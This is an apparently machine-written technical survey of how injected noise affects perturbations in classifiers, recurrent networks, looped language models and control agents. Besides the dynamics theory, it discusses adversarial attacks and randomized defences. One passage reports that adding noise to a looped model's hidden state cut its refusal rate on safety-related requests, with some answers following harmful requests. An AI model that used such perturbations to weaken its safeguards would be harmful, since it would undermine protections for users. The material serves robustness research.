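# Does randomness injected into an AI system dampen or amplify perturbations?

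## What it means for noise to dampen or amplify a perturbation

Injected noise is the random numbers that designers add to an AI system on purpose, and many systems use it. A chatbot usually picks each word at random, favouring the more probable ones, so the same question can bring different answers. An image generator starts from random static and turns it into a picture over many steps. Some classifiers, programs that sort images or other inputs into categories, add random noise to a photograph before labelling it because their designers hope this will make attacks less effective.

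The same systems are also subject to perturbations, which are small changes to an input, an internal state or an early piece of output. An attacker, a dirty sensor or the system's own earlier error can cause one. Some perturbations die out as the system runs, while others grow until the final output bears no resemblance to what it would have been. Injected noise dampens a perturbation if the effect is smaller than it would have been without the noise, and amplifies it if the effect is larger. But "the effect" can mean at least three different quantities, and the same noise can increase one while decreasing another.

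Before anyone measures the effect, both dampening and amplification are plausible. An attack tuned to one exact computation may fail when the computation changes slightly on every run, and averaging over many runs tends to cancel random errors. But every random draw adds an error, and a system that amplifies small errors will amplify the random ones too.

Theoretical results on attacks against image classifiers differ on whether randomness helps. An early defence paper, quoted in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023), said that "randomization at inference time makes the network much more robust to adversarial images". *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proved that for any deterministic classifier, some randomized classifier does better under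 attack. Its randomized method kept 55% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, compared with 42% for the usual defence of training on attacked images. But *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* proved that for every randomized classifier with two possible labels, there is a deterministic one that does at least as well under attack.

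The two theorems do not directly contradict each other, because the proof by Pinot and colleagues assumes an attacker who is penalized for perturbing, and the two-label theorem allows the deterministic classifier to come from a broader family than the classifiers in the random mixture. Within a restricted family, randomizing can help. Suppose an attacker can fool classifier A with one small change and classifier B with another, but no single change fools both. If the defender flips a coin between A and B after the attacker has chosen a change, the attack works half the time instead of always. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a toy data set on which every straight-line classifier has an error rate of at least 1/3 under attack, while a coin flip between two of them has an error rate of 1/4. For more than two labels, *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*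 (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs data distributions on which even the best deterministic classifier does significantly worse than a randomized one.

All of this work measures the probability of a wrong label, not how far the perturbation pushed any single run. The 2023 theorems assume an attacker who knows everything about the system except the random draws. The measured probability also assumes that the attacker gets only one try. The defence is weaker against someone who can repeat the attack until a random draw produces a wrong label.

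### Where and when the noise enters

The simplest place to inject noise is the input. In classifiers, designers also commonly add it to the activations of an intermediate layer or to the network's weights. In a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, they can add it to the hidden state, the internal memory carried from each step to the next. Noise can also enter when the system chooses an output, as when a language model samples a word, or an agent controlling a robot samples an action, instead of always taking the one with the highest score. Diffusion models, which generate outputs by removing noise step by step, often add a little fresh noise between steps.

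Where noise enters a system determines which later computations it affects. Noise added to the input passes once through the whole computation. Noise added to a hidden state enters again at every step, and each draw affects all later steps. When a language model samples an unusual word, it then predicts the rest of the text partly from that word.

The effect of noise also depends on when it is added. Machine-learning engineers have added noise to training inputs for decades to stop a model from fitting accidents of its training data. This noise changes the weights of the finished system. If the designer switches it off after training, two runs on the same input give identical results, and the noise can affect perturbations only through the changed weights. Noise in the running system acts directly on each run, and it can hide a perturbation as well as change it.

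### Random and worst-case perturbations

When an input has many dimensions, a perturbation in a random direction has much less effect than one of the same size in the most damaging direction. Suppose a classifier's boundary between two labels is flat and an image lies at distance r from it. An attacker can push the image straight to the boundary with a perturbation of length r. A random perturbation in n dimensions moves the image toward the boundary by only about 1/√n of its length, so it has to be about √n times as long. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this for flat boundaries and extended it to curved ones with small curvature. Their estimates matched measurements on deep image networks.

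For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528 and the factor is about 390. A classifier can therefore withstand random noise hundreds of times larger than the smallest successful attack, which is part of why adding noise to an input is a workable defence. It also means that testing with random perturbations reveals very little about robustness to attackers. Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who is limited to m randomly chosen directions and picks the best perturbation within them. The required length falls to √(n/m) times the minimum, so an attacker with only 1% of the directions needs a perturbation just ten times as long as the smallest one.

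### Three measures of the effect

The most direct way to see what a perturbation does in a noisy system is to run the system twice on the same random numbers, once with the perturbation and once without. In software, this usually means using the same random seed. The distance between the two runs is the shared-noise gap. Because both runs have the same noise, any difference between them comes from the perturbation.

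*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to comparing language models, with a different model in each of the paired runs. Sharing the random numbers changes which outputs are paired but leaves each model's probabilities the same. The variance of the score difference under independent noise equals the variance under shared noise plus twice the covariance of the two scores. The shared-noise comparison is therefore more precise when two models tend to succeed and fail on the same draws, and on three standard benchmarks it needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. When the outputs are words rather than numbers, the gap between them also depends on how the sampler turns random numbers into words. The paper uses samplers under which a chosen word stays chosen if its probability rises.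 The default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, already has this property.

In a system that runs for many steps, the Lyapunov exponent summarizes how the shared-noise gap changes over time. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula for the largest exponent:

λ = limit of (1/t) · ln(gap at step t / gap at the start),

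for a vanishingly small starting gap and a long run. Roughly, the gap behaves like its starting value times e^(λt). A negative exponent means that nearby runs converge, a positive one that they separate. If they separate but stay within a bounded region, the system is chaotic.

A system with many internal variables has one exponent for each direction. A small random nudge almost always has some component along the fastest-growing direction. That component eventually dominates, so the difference between random and worst-case perturbations shrinks over long runs. In *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020) compute the exponents of recurrent networks by multiplying together the matrices that carry a small change in the hidden state from one step to the next. They also note that when random inputs drive the network, the exponents depend on the distribution of those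 inputs and are the same for every sequence drawn from it.

Both runs must use the same noise. Toral, Mirasso and colleagues (2001), in *Analytical and Numerical Studies of Noise-induced Synchronization of Chaotic Systems*, point out that if the random number generator were treated as part of the system and its seed changed between runs, the exponent would be positive and very large, but only because a new seed gives a completely different sequence of random numbers.

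Distribution distance compares the probabilities of the possible outputs with and without the perturbation, ignoring how runs are paired. The usual measure is total variation, the largest difference between the two cases in the probability of any event. It is 0 when the perturbation changes no probabilities and 1 when a single output always reveals whether the perturbation was present. If the two cases are equally likely, someone who sees one output can correctly guess which case produced it with probability at most (1 + total variation)/2.

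For two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with equal variance, Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, state an exact formula. If the means lie d standard deviations apart, the total variation is

2Φ(d/2) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below z. A separation of 0.1 standard deviations gives 4%, one standard deviation gives 38%, and four give 95%.

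Later processing can never increase total variation. This is a form of the data-processing inequality, which Polyanskiy and Wu (2014), in *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints*, call a basic tenet of information theory. Noise on the input therefore limits how much a perturbation can affect the output. If the input shifts by 0.1 under Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the probability of any output can change by at most 4 percentage points, whatever the system does next. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the majority answer, uses this kind of bound to calculate a certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation can change the answer.

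A noisy system can have a larger or smaller distribution distance than a noise-free one. Suppose a language model gives two candidate words probabilities of 60% and 40%, and a perturbation shifts them to 58% and 42%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word, produces the same word both times, so the distance is 0. With sampling, the distance is 0.02. Now suppose the perturbation shifts the probabilities from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%. Greedy decoding switches words, so the distance is 1, while with sampling it is still 0.02. For a small perturbation, sampling therefore greatly reduces the distance if the most probable word changes and slightly increases it otherwise.

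The run-to-run spread is how much repeated runs on the same input differ because of the noise alone, usually measured as a standard deviation when the outputs are numerical. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this spread separately from the effect of a perturbation in tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as calling software tools. The outcome-consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. Robustness to rewording is the accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent that succeeds on exactly half its attempts at every task, whatever the wording, scores 0 for consistency and 1 for robustness. Based on tests across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues identify consistency as one of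 the areas that most need work. The tests exclude deliberate attacks.

### A worked example with additive noise

Consider a system whose state is a single number x. At each step it multiplies the state by 1.1 and adds a fresh Gaussian random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) + noise.

One run starts at 0 and the perturbed run starts at 0.1. If both use the same random numbers, the noise cancels when one subtracts one run from the other, and only the factor 1.1 remains:

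gap(t+1) = 1.1 · gap(t).

After 50 steps the gap is 0.1 × 1.1^50, or about 11.7, which is 117 times the starting perturbation. The gap is the same in every pair of runs, whatever random values are drawn, and it would be the same without noise. The Lyapunov exponent is ln 1.1, or about 0.095, with or without noise.

The noise also accumulates, because each draw grows by 10% at every later step. After 50 steps its variance is 1 + 1.1² + 1.1⁴ + … + 1.1⁹⁸ ≈ 65,600, so the run-to-run standard deviation is about 256. The two output distributions are therefore Gaussians with equal variance and means 11.7 apart, or d = 11.7/256 ≈ 0.046 standard deviations. The formula for total variation gives about 1.8%.

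The table sets this beside the same system without noise, and beside a system that multiplies by 0.9 instead of 1.1.

| System, after 50 steps | Shared-noise gap | Run-to-run spread | Distribution distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1.1, no noise | 11.7 | 0 | 100% |
| Factor 1.1, noise | 11.7 | 256 | 1.8% |
| Factor 0.9, no noise | 0.0005 | 0 | 100% |
| Factor 0.9, noise | 0.0005 | 2.3 | 0.009% |

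For the factor 1.1, noise does not reduce the shared-noise gap, but an observer can hardly detect the perturbation's effect because the distribution distance falls from 100% to 1.8%. Given one output and asked whether the run started at 0 or at 0.1, the best possible guesser is right 50.9% of the time. A single pair of runs with shared random numbers is enough to establish the shift of 11.7. Comparing averages over independent runs would take about 7,500 runs from each starting point to have an 80% chance of establishing it at the usual 5% significance level.

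This is called masking, where noise makes the effect of a perturbation hard to detect without making the perturbation smaller. In the example, the noise also does far more harm than the perturbation it masks. Suppose the system fails when its state ends up above 100 or below -100. Without noise, neither starting point leads to failure. With noise, about 70% of runs fail, with or without the perturbation.

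With randomization, an attacker who cannot see the draws and gets only one attempt can shift the probability of any outcome by at most 1.8 percentage points. This is a real limit if only the attacker's influence matters, but it depends on how much noise the designer adds. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 1, the spread falls to 2.6 and the distribution distance rises to 98%, while the gap stays at 11.7. The protection also weakens against an attacker who can fix the seed or average over many runs.

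The gap and the distance can differ so much because they pair the runs differently. According to a standard result that Devroye and colleagues use, if the total variation is 1.8%, perturbed and unperturbed outcomes can be paired so that 98.2% of the pairs are equal. That pairing would combine runs that had different noise, whereas runs with the same noise differ by 11.7 every time. The relevant pairing depends on the question. Finding out what the perturbation did to a particular run, given the draws it received, requires pairing runs that had the same noise.

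The distribution distance in this example falls from 4.4% after one step to 2.0% after ten, then settles at about 1.8%. It levels off above zero because the system amplifies the perturbation and the early noise alike. All the noise together is equivalent to a random error of about 2.2 in the starting point, compared with a perturbation of 0.1, and that ratio hardly changes after the first steps. Polyanskiy and Wu studied chains of noisy relays in which each relay may process and re-amplify what it receives, but only within a limit on the signal's average power. In those chains, the trace of the original message fades to nothing, whatever the relays do. The state in this example can grow without limit, so a faint trace of the perturbation survives.

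With the factor 0.9, the perturbation shrinks. The gap after 50 steps is 0.1 × 0.9^50, about 0.0005, and the Lyapunov exponent is −0.105. The noise does not cause this, since the gap shrinks just as fast without it. The noise adds a permanent spread between runs, which levels off at 2.3 because old draws fade as new ones arrive. In *A Contraction Theory Approach to Stochastic Incremental Stability*, Pham, Tabareau and Slotine (2007) proved the general version for contracting systems, those in which any two noise-free runs converge exponentially. If two runs start apart and receive independent noise, their mean squared distance stays below C/λ plus a term that begins at the initial squared distance and decays exponentially, where C bounds the strength of the noise and λ is here the rate of contraction. The effect of the starting difference disappears, but the runs do not converge as they would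 with shared noise.

### When additive noise does change the gap

The noise does not affect the gap in this example because the system is linear and multiplies a gap by the same factor in every state. In a nonlinear system, the factor varies with the state. Additive noise still cancels when one run is subtracted from the other, but it moves both runs into states where gaps grow faster or slower. Multiplicative noise, whose size depends on the state, does not cancel and changes the factor directly.

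Additive noise can dampen a perturbation by shrinking the gap itself. Toral and colleagues studied a system that maps each number x to exp(−((x − 0.5)/0.3)²), a bell-shaped curve. Without noise the system is chaotic, with an exponent of about 0.53, so nearby runs separate by a factor of roughly 1.7 per step. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2 added at each step, the exponent drops to −0.17, and runs that receive the same noise move closer together until they coincide. The noise doesn't change the slope of the curve at any given x, but noisy runs spend more of their time on the flat parts, where gaps shrink. For another map, steep in the middle and gentle outside, Toral and colleagues proved that strong enough noise always makes the exponent negative, because it keeps pushing the state into the gentle region.

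Toral and colleagues recount a case that shows why claims of this kind need careful checking. An earlier, much-disputed paper had reported that shared noise makes runs of the logistic map, a textbook chaotic system, merge. Critics showed that the exponent in that case stays positive and that the runs merged because of limited computer precision. Once two simulated runs agree in every stored digit, they remain identical, even though exact arithmetic would have driven them apart again. The noise in that study also had a non-zero average, because the simulation discarded draws that would have pushed the state out of range, which in effect changed the system itself.

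## Recurrent networks with noise in the hidden state

The hidden state of a recurrent network is a list of numbers. In the notation of Vogt and colleagues, the plainest rule for updating it at each step is

h(t) = φ(V·h(t−1) + U·x(t) + b).

Here x(t) is the new input, b is a constant, training sets the values of the matrices V and U, and φ is a function applied to each number separately. A common choice for φ is tanh, whose S-shaped curve is steep near zero and flat far from it.

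Each step multiplies a small change in the hidden state by the Jacobian, the matrix of the update's slopes. For this network, the Jacobian at step t is J(t) = D(t)·V, where the diagonal matrix D(t) holds the slope of φ at each unit's current position. A small perturbation u therefore becomes J(t)···J(2)·J(1)·u after t steps. The same weights can amplify or dampen a perturbation, depending on the current state. For example, in a network with a single tanh unit and a weight of 1.5, the slope of tanh is about 1 when the quantity inside it is near 0, so the step enlarges the perturbation by half. When that quantity is 2, the slope is 0.07 and the step shrinks the perturbation to about a tenth of its size.

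Training depends on the same products, because they multiply the error signal that adjusts the weights as it travels backwards through the network. This signal tends to explode in a network that strongly amplifies perturbations and to vanish in one that strongly dampens them. When it vanishes, the network cannot learn from events far back in the sequence.

Multiplicative noise, unlike additive noise, changes the Jacobians directly, and its effect is easiest to see in an equation with one variable.

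### Typical runs and rare runs

That equation comes from Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural SDE*. They worked with networks that treat depth as continuous time, so that a differential equation carries the hidden state from input to output, and they added noise to the equation. Their toy example is

dx = x dt + σx dB,

where dB is a fresh Gaussian draw with variance dt and σ sets the strength of the noise. Without noise, x grows as e^t, and so does any gap between two runs. With noise, the solution is

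x(t) = x(0)·exp((1 − σ²/2)·t + σB(t)).

B(t), the sum of the draws so far, typically grows only like √t, so the sign of 1 − σ²/2 determines the eventual outcome of almost every run.

Multiplicative noise slows the growth of a typical path even when the noise averages zero. Suppose a quantity rises or falls by 50% with equal probability. Its expected value stays the same, but one rise and one fall leave 75% of the original amount. Multiplicative noise has this effect continuously, lowering the typical path's growth rate by σ²/2.

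Liu and colleagues simulated the equation with σ = 2.8. The typical growth rate is then 1 − 3.92 = −2.92, so almost every run shrinks towards zero, but the mean of x² grows at the rate 2 + σ² = 9.84. If x starts at 1, its median at time 5 is about 0.0000005, and only about 1% of runs are above their starting value. The root-mean-square value is about 48 billion because a tiny number of runs become extremely large. The plain average is e^5, or 148, the same as without noise. The paper plots the average of multiple simulated runs to smooth out early volatility, but a modest number of runs will almost always include none of the rare ones that produce the growth in the true average.

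The paper also misprints the solution, with 1 − σ² instead of 1 − σ²/2, and concludes that σ > 1 is enough for stability. The correct threshold is √2 (about 1.41), so at σ = 1.2 typical runs still grow at a rate of 0.28. A general corollary later in the paper has the correct term, as does *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2021).

Mathematicians have studied this effect, called stabilization by noise, for decades. *Long-Time Stability Analysis for Stochastic Evolution Equations with Multiplicative Noise* (2026) finds the same kind of threshold for a broader class of equations. A system with net growth rate r becomes stable along almost every path once the noise intensity exceeds √(2r), although the same noise may destabilize the averages. *Stability for the stochastic heat equation with multiplicative noise via finite-dimensional feedback* (2026) notes that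 stability of typical paths and stability of the mean square are no longer equivalent when the noise is multiplicative. A designer can use the typical path to judge ordinary performance but needs the mean square to rule out occasional enormous errors. In the toy equation, noise always makes the mean square worse.

The toy equation is also a poor model of a defence because it is linear. Two runs with the same noise multiply their starting values by the same random factor, so if one starts at 1 and the other at 1.1, the second always stays 10% larger. The gap shrinks in a typical run, but the signal shrinks in proportion, so a classifier that uses relative sizes is no better protected.

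The noise masks the perturbation. The logarithm of x is Gaussian with standard deviation σ√t, and a 10% increase in the starting value shifts it by only 0.095. At σ = 2.8 and time 1, the total variation distance between the two outcome distributions is about 1.4%, although the ratio between paired runs is always exactly 1.1.

In a nonlinear network the ratio can change, but the stability result also applies to differences the network needs to preserve. In the network that Liu and colleagues built, the image enters only as the starting state. Their corollary covers noise proportional to the hidden state, and it guarantees that any two starting states converge if σ² > 2L, where L limits how fast the noise-free equation can drive states apart. This applies to a photograph and its attacked copy, but also to photographs of a cat and a lorry. If run for long enough, such a network would lose the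 information it needs to tell images apart. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that too much noise would remove all useful features, and they used weaker noise in their experiments.

### Experiments with the noise left on

Liu and colleagues kept the noise on at test time and averaged the outputs of several noisy passes. They also tested the same networks with the noise switched off after training, which separates the effect of noise during training from its effect at test time. Dropout-style noise, which is proportional in size to the network's current update, worked best. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 81.6% without noise to 83.6% with noise in training only, and to 84.6% with noise at test time as well. On STL-10, another set of photographs, the corresponding figures were 58.0%, 61.3% and 62.1%.

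The next test used photographs with blur, fog and other defects that had not appeared in training, at five levels of severity. At the worst level on CIFAR-10, the noise-free network scored 53.0%, the one with training noise 53.8%, and the one with noise throughout 56.0%. The fully noisy network's lead of 3 percentage points over the noise-free one was the same as on clean images, and both lost 28.6 points between clean and badly corrupted images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, the fully noisy network was 2.6 points better on clean images and 0.4 points worse at the highest level of corruption. In these tests, noise mostly made the classifier more accurate overall, with little sign that it reduced the accuracy lost to corruption.

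The noisy networks kept higher accuracy than the noise-free one under deliberate attack on all three data sets. Each attack adjusted the perturbation over several steps by following the gradient, the direction in which the network's error rises fastest. When a network draws fresh noise on every pass, that gradient is random, so part of the advantage may come from misleading the attacker.

The most direct evidence about the shared-noise gap is a plot from Liu and colleagues, who fed clean and attacked versions of a CIFAR-10 image through the network and recorded the difference between the hidden states at each depth. The difference accumulated much more slowly with dropout-style noise than without it. But the plot covers only one image, and it shows the absolute gap, which would also be smaller if the noise had shrunk the signal.

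### Noise during training as a penalty

Lim and colleagues added Gaussian noise, part additive and part multiplicative, to the hidden state at every step of training. They set the noise to zero at test time, so any benefit must come from the weights.

Their first theorem explains how noise changes the weights. Suppose the noise moves the final hidden state by a small random amount e with mean zero. Half the time this might lower the loss, the number that training tries to minimize, and half the time raise it, and to a first approximation the two cancel. What remains is the curvature. In one dimension,

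average loss ≈ loss without noise + ½ · (curvature of the loss) · (variance of e).

The variance of e depends on how strongly the network amplifies noise. The Jacobians of the remaining steps multiply the noise added at step m, so the theorem's main penalty term sums the squared size of the amplified noise over all steps, weighted by the curvature of the loss. Training can reduce this term by finding weights that keep the Jacobian products small, which means stable dynamics, or by finding a region where the loss is flat.

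In the linear system from the previous section, the variance accumulated after 50 steps with unit noise is about 65,600 for a factor of 1.1 and about 5.3 for a factor of 0.9. With equal curvature, the penalty on the amplifying system is therefore about 12,500 times larger, even though the training objective contains no explicit penalty. The derivation assumes weak noise and a smooth φ. It also produces a second term, which can be negative but becomes negligible when the network's time steps are short.

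A second theorem connects the Jacobians to the classification margin, the distance that an input can move in any direction before its label changes. The margin is at least

score / (C · sum of the sizes of the Jacobian products),

where the score measures how clearly the output favours the correct label and C is a constant of the network. Smaller products therefore guarantee a larger margin, as long as the score does not fall with them. Lim and colleagues warn about the cost: if the products become too small, gradients vanish and the network loses long-term memory.

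Their third theorem is a version of stabilization by noise for recurrent networks. If the difference in noise between two runs is always between s₁ and s₂ times the gap between their hidden states, noise adds −s₁² + s₂²/2 to the theorem's upper bound on the Lyapunov exponent. This term is negative only if s₁ is more than about 71% of s₂, so noise lowers the bound only when the difference in noise is a roughly constant multiple of the gap. Purely additive noise doesn't change the bound.

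This third theorem probably explains little of what the experiments found, and the training penalty is the better explanation. Lim and colleagues trained with multiplicative noise levels of 0.02 and 0.03 and tested without noise. In the toy equation, noise of strength 0.02 would lower the exponent by only 0.0002.

The experiments used networks with 128 hidden units and averaged results over ten training runs. The first task was to recognize a handwritten digit from its 784 pixels, presented one at a time. The second was a harder version in which the pixels arrived in a fixed scrambled order. The third was to tell normal from abnormal heartbeats in an electrocardiogram. The table compares the noise-trained network with the Lipschitz RNN, its counterpart without noise. For the two digit tasks, it shows results for the stronger of two noise settings.

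| Task and perturbation at test time | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, clean | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Digits, white noise of 0.3 | 47.1% | 73.5% |
| Digits, 10% of pixels forced to an extreme value | 73.5% | 85.5% |
| Digits, attack of size 0.1 | 58.9% | 86.8% |
| Digits, attack of size 0.15 | 37.1% | 70.6% |
| Scrambled digits, clean | 95.9% | 94.7% |
| Scrambled digits, white noise of 0.3 | 83.7% | 94.4% |
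| Scrambled digits, 10% of pixels forced to an extreme value | 70.8% | 90.5% |
| Heartbeats, clean | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Heartbeats, white noise of 1.2 | 88.9% | 92.6% |
| Heartbeats, multiplicative noise of 1.2 | 95.6% | 96.5% |

These gains are much larger than those of Liu and colleagues, and on the digits they far exceed any change in clean accuracy, although clean accuracy falls by 1.2 points on the scrambled digits. The finished network is deterministic, so random gradients cannot have weakened the attack. However, the attack was the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack that is weaker than the multi-step attack in the earlier paper. Every noisy network also received both kinds of noise, so the results do not show which kind helped.

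Later work suggests that this protection depends on which directions the noise covers. *Stable by Construction* (2026) analyses noise added during training to models that predict physical systems over long periods, and concludes that it encourages stability in the regions and directions covered by the random samples. Noise can also be designed to cover particular directions. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) builds on an experiment in which noise modelled on rotations of some images made a network more robust to rotations of others.

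### Fluctuating input can suppress chaos

Additive noise can also shrink the gap between trajectories while a network runs. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, simulated networks of 1,000 tanh units with random, untrained connections. Without input, activity in a large network of this kind dies out when the connections are weak and becomes chaotic when their strength passes a critical value. Engelken and colleagues drove every unit with its own white noise and calculated the Lyapunov exponents for runs that received identical noise. Stronger noise lowered the largest exponent, and strong enough noise made it negative, so that runs from different starting states converged.

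They give two reasons. First, the noise pushes more units into the flat parts of tanh, where the slope is close to zero and perturbations shrink. Noise stabilized the bell-shaped map in the previous section in the same way. Second, the noise makes successive Jacobians less alike, so a perturbation is less likely to keep growing in the same direction over many steps.

To suppress chaos, the noise has to reach enough of the neurons. *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network* (2023) derived the exponent for networks in which only some neurons receive input. If the proportion receiving input is below a critical value, even very strong input cannot suppress the chaos. That critical value depends only on how chaotic the network is without input. The noise should also differ between neurons, since *Input correlations impede suppression of chaos and learning in balanced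 rate networks* (2022) found that correlated input suppresses chaos less well.

As in the toy equation, a network whose runs all converge loses information about where it started. *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025) gives a bound for networks in which every step shrinks gaps by at least a factor κ, with κ below 1. Once any initial difference has faded, disturbances of size d at every step can push the state at most d/(1 − κ) from its undisturbed course. This limit is 10d for κ = 0.9 and 2d for κ = 0.5. But after 20 steps, up to 12% of an early difference may remain with κ = 0.9, and at most a millionth with κ = 0.5.

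### State-space and looped models

The older experiments used small recurrent networks, and most language models now have a different design. But recurrence has returned in two forms, and researchers tested both in 2025 and 2026.

State-space models such as Mamba carry a hidden state from step to step with an update that is linear in the state. Noise is still used to help train them. *Mamba-Assisted Non-Markovian Closure for Reduced-Order Modeling* (2026) describes a Mamba model that has to simulate a physical system using its own predictions as input. Training added noise with a standard deviation of 0.0005 to the normalized inputs, but only between 10% and 80% of the way through, so that the last fifth could refine the model on clean data.

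A steadier hidden state does not necessarily improve the output. *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating* (2025) trained Mamba-based forecasters with an explicit stability penalty instead of noise. Under five kinds of input corruption, the average peak size of the hidden state fell from 0.267 to 0.256, and violations of a stability condition fell from 0.023 to 0.005. The forecasting error under corruption did not change.

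The second form is the looped transformer. A transformer is the kind of network behind most language models, and a looped one applies the same block of layers several times before it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The hidden state passes through the same function repeatedly, so perturbations multiply as they do in a recurrent network. *Rectified Looped Transformer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual design, in which each loop's output becomes the next loop's input, with one that moves the hidden state only 1/k of the way towards the new output when k loops are left to run.

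If one pass through the block can at most double a gap, eight loops of the usual design can multiply it by up to 2⁸ = 256. In the interpolating design, the eight factors are 9/8, 8/7 and so on up to 2, so the gap grows at most ninefold. Li and colleagues prove that, in general, the worst case grows exponentially with the number of loops in the usual design but only polynomially in the interpolating design.

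Experiments tested this by injecting Gaussian noise into language models with 278 million parameters. When the noise was added to the starting state, the final state moved less in the interpolating model. As with the toy equation, this comparison is weak because the interpolating model's states are also smaller. Over eight loops they shrank to 0.65 times their size after the first loop, while the usual model's states grew to 5.08 times. The effect on predictions is better evidence. The noise only did harm in both models, but the interpolation limited it. With noise of level 0.5 added to the block's output at every loop, the loss rose by 0.61 nats per token in the interpolating model and by 2.86 in the usual one. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty, rose by a factor of 1.8 in the interpolating model and 17 in the usual one. The interpolation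 weakens noise in the block's output before it reaches the next loop, and the advantage was smaller when the noise entered after the interpolation.

Whether a looped model recovers from noise may depend on where it keeps the prompt. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the starting state at the last prompt position in eight looped models (*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, 2026). In five of them, which the paper calls carry loops, the prompt enters once and afterwards exists only in the looping state. The other three, called re-read loops, start from a random state and receive the prompt again at every iteration.

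When the noise was four times as large as the state, all the carry loops produced broken text or fluent text unrelated to the prompt. When it was twice as large, one of them, Ouro-1.4B, still wrote fluently but refused only 25% of safety-related requests, compared with 73% without noise. Only 12 of the 73 answers that changed from refusals followed the harmful request. Another 24 answered a harmless misreading of it, and 25 began a line of reasoning that never reached an answer.

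The re-read loops kept their usual rates of refusal and broken text even when the noise was 50 times as large as the hidden state, but individual answers changed. Under the strongest noise, Huginn, one of these models, answered differently on 14 of the 90 prompts it had refused without noise and refused 15 others, so its overall refusal rate stayed at 7%.

The factor of 50 overstates the difference, because a loop that re-reads the prompt starts from a random state that contains nothing about the prompt, so the model loses no information when that state is destroyed. The comparison also cannot show how much of the recovery comes from training with random starting states, because the same three models that were trained this way also re-read the prompt and were trained with varying numbers of loops.

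## Control agents with memory: stochastic and deterministic policies

A control agent, such as a program that steers a simulated robot, works in a loop. It receives an observation, its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) selects an action, and the action changes the environment and therefore the next observation. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A single observation may leave out something important, such as how fast an object is moving. The agent then needs memory, and a recurrent policy keeps it in a hidden state:

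h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t)),

where o(t) is the observation and the action depends on both h(t) and o(t).

Random numbers can enter an agent with memory in three ways. A stochastic policy samples its actions, while a deterministic one always takes the same action in the same situation. Some agents sample part of the hidden state, so two runs with identical observations can end up with different memories. Designers can also add noise during training only.

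Dreamer V3 is an agent with a sampled hidden state. It learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on sequences that the model generates. *Gradient-based Planning with World Models* (2023) describes the basic design, in which the memory has a deterministic part, h(t), and a random part, z(t). The deterministic part depends on the previous memory and action, and the random part is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on h(t). Each draw of z then feeds into the next h. The design is meant to keep predictable information in h and unpredictable information in z.

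### A loop can amplify what the network dampens

Whether a perturbation grows depends on the agent and the environment together. Take an object that drifts away from its target by 20% per step unless the agent pushes it back, and an agent that remembers a running average of past distances:

s(t+1) = 1.2·s(t) + a(t)
h(t+1) = 0.5·h(t) + 0.5·s(t)
a(t) = −k·h(t).

Here, s is the distance from the target and k is how strongly the agent reacts. The environment by itself amplifies perturbations, but the network by itself dampens them, because the gap between two copies of the memory halves at every step if both receive the same observations.

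With k = 0.4, the agent stabilizes the loop, and gaps eventually shrink by about 11% per step. With k = 0.1, the corrections are too weak, and gaps grow by 12% per step. With k = 1, gaps oscillate and grow by about 5% per step because the agent reacts strongly to an outdated average. The loop is stable only for k between 0.2 and 0.8, although the memory is equally stable for every k. As in the linear example in the first section, additive noise would not change these rates.

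### Chaos in trained control agents

Young and Pugeault measured Lyapunov exponents for the whole loop in seven simulated tasks. In the three simple tasks, the agent moves a point mass to a target, balances a pole on a cart, or swings the pole up and then balances it. In the other four, a two-legged walker has to stand, walk or run, or a "cheetah" has to run. The simulators are deterministic.

Young and Pugeault trained Dreamer V3 and two agents without memory, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which learns a stochastic policy, and Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (TD3), which learns a deterministic one. They trained each agent three times per task. They then displaced each state variable by 10⁻⁴ in 20 starting states and tracked the resulting gaps for 1,000 steps, rescaling them every ten steps to keep them small. They also tested a controller that takes no action, whose largest exponent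 was zero in every task.

On the three simple tasks, SAC and TD3 had negative exponents, so perturbed runs converged. Dreamer was mildly chaotic, with largest exponents between 0.015 and 0.033. On the walker and cheetah tasks, all three agents were chaotic. Dreamer's exponent for walking was 0.161, which means the gap between runs doubles about every four steps. At that rate, a gap of 10⁻⁴ would reach 1 after 57 steps, compared with 370 steps for balancing the pole.

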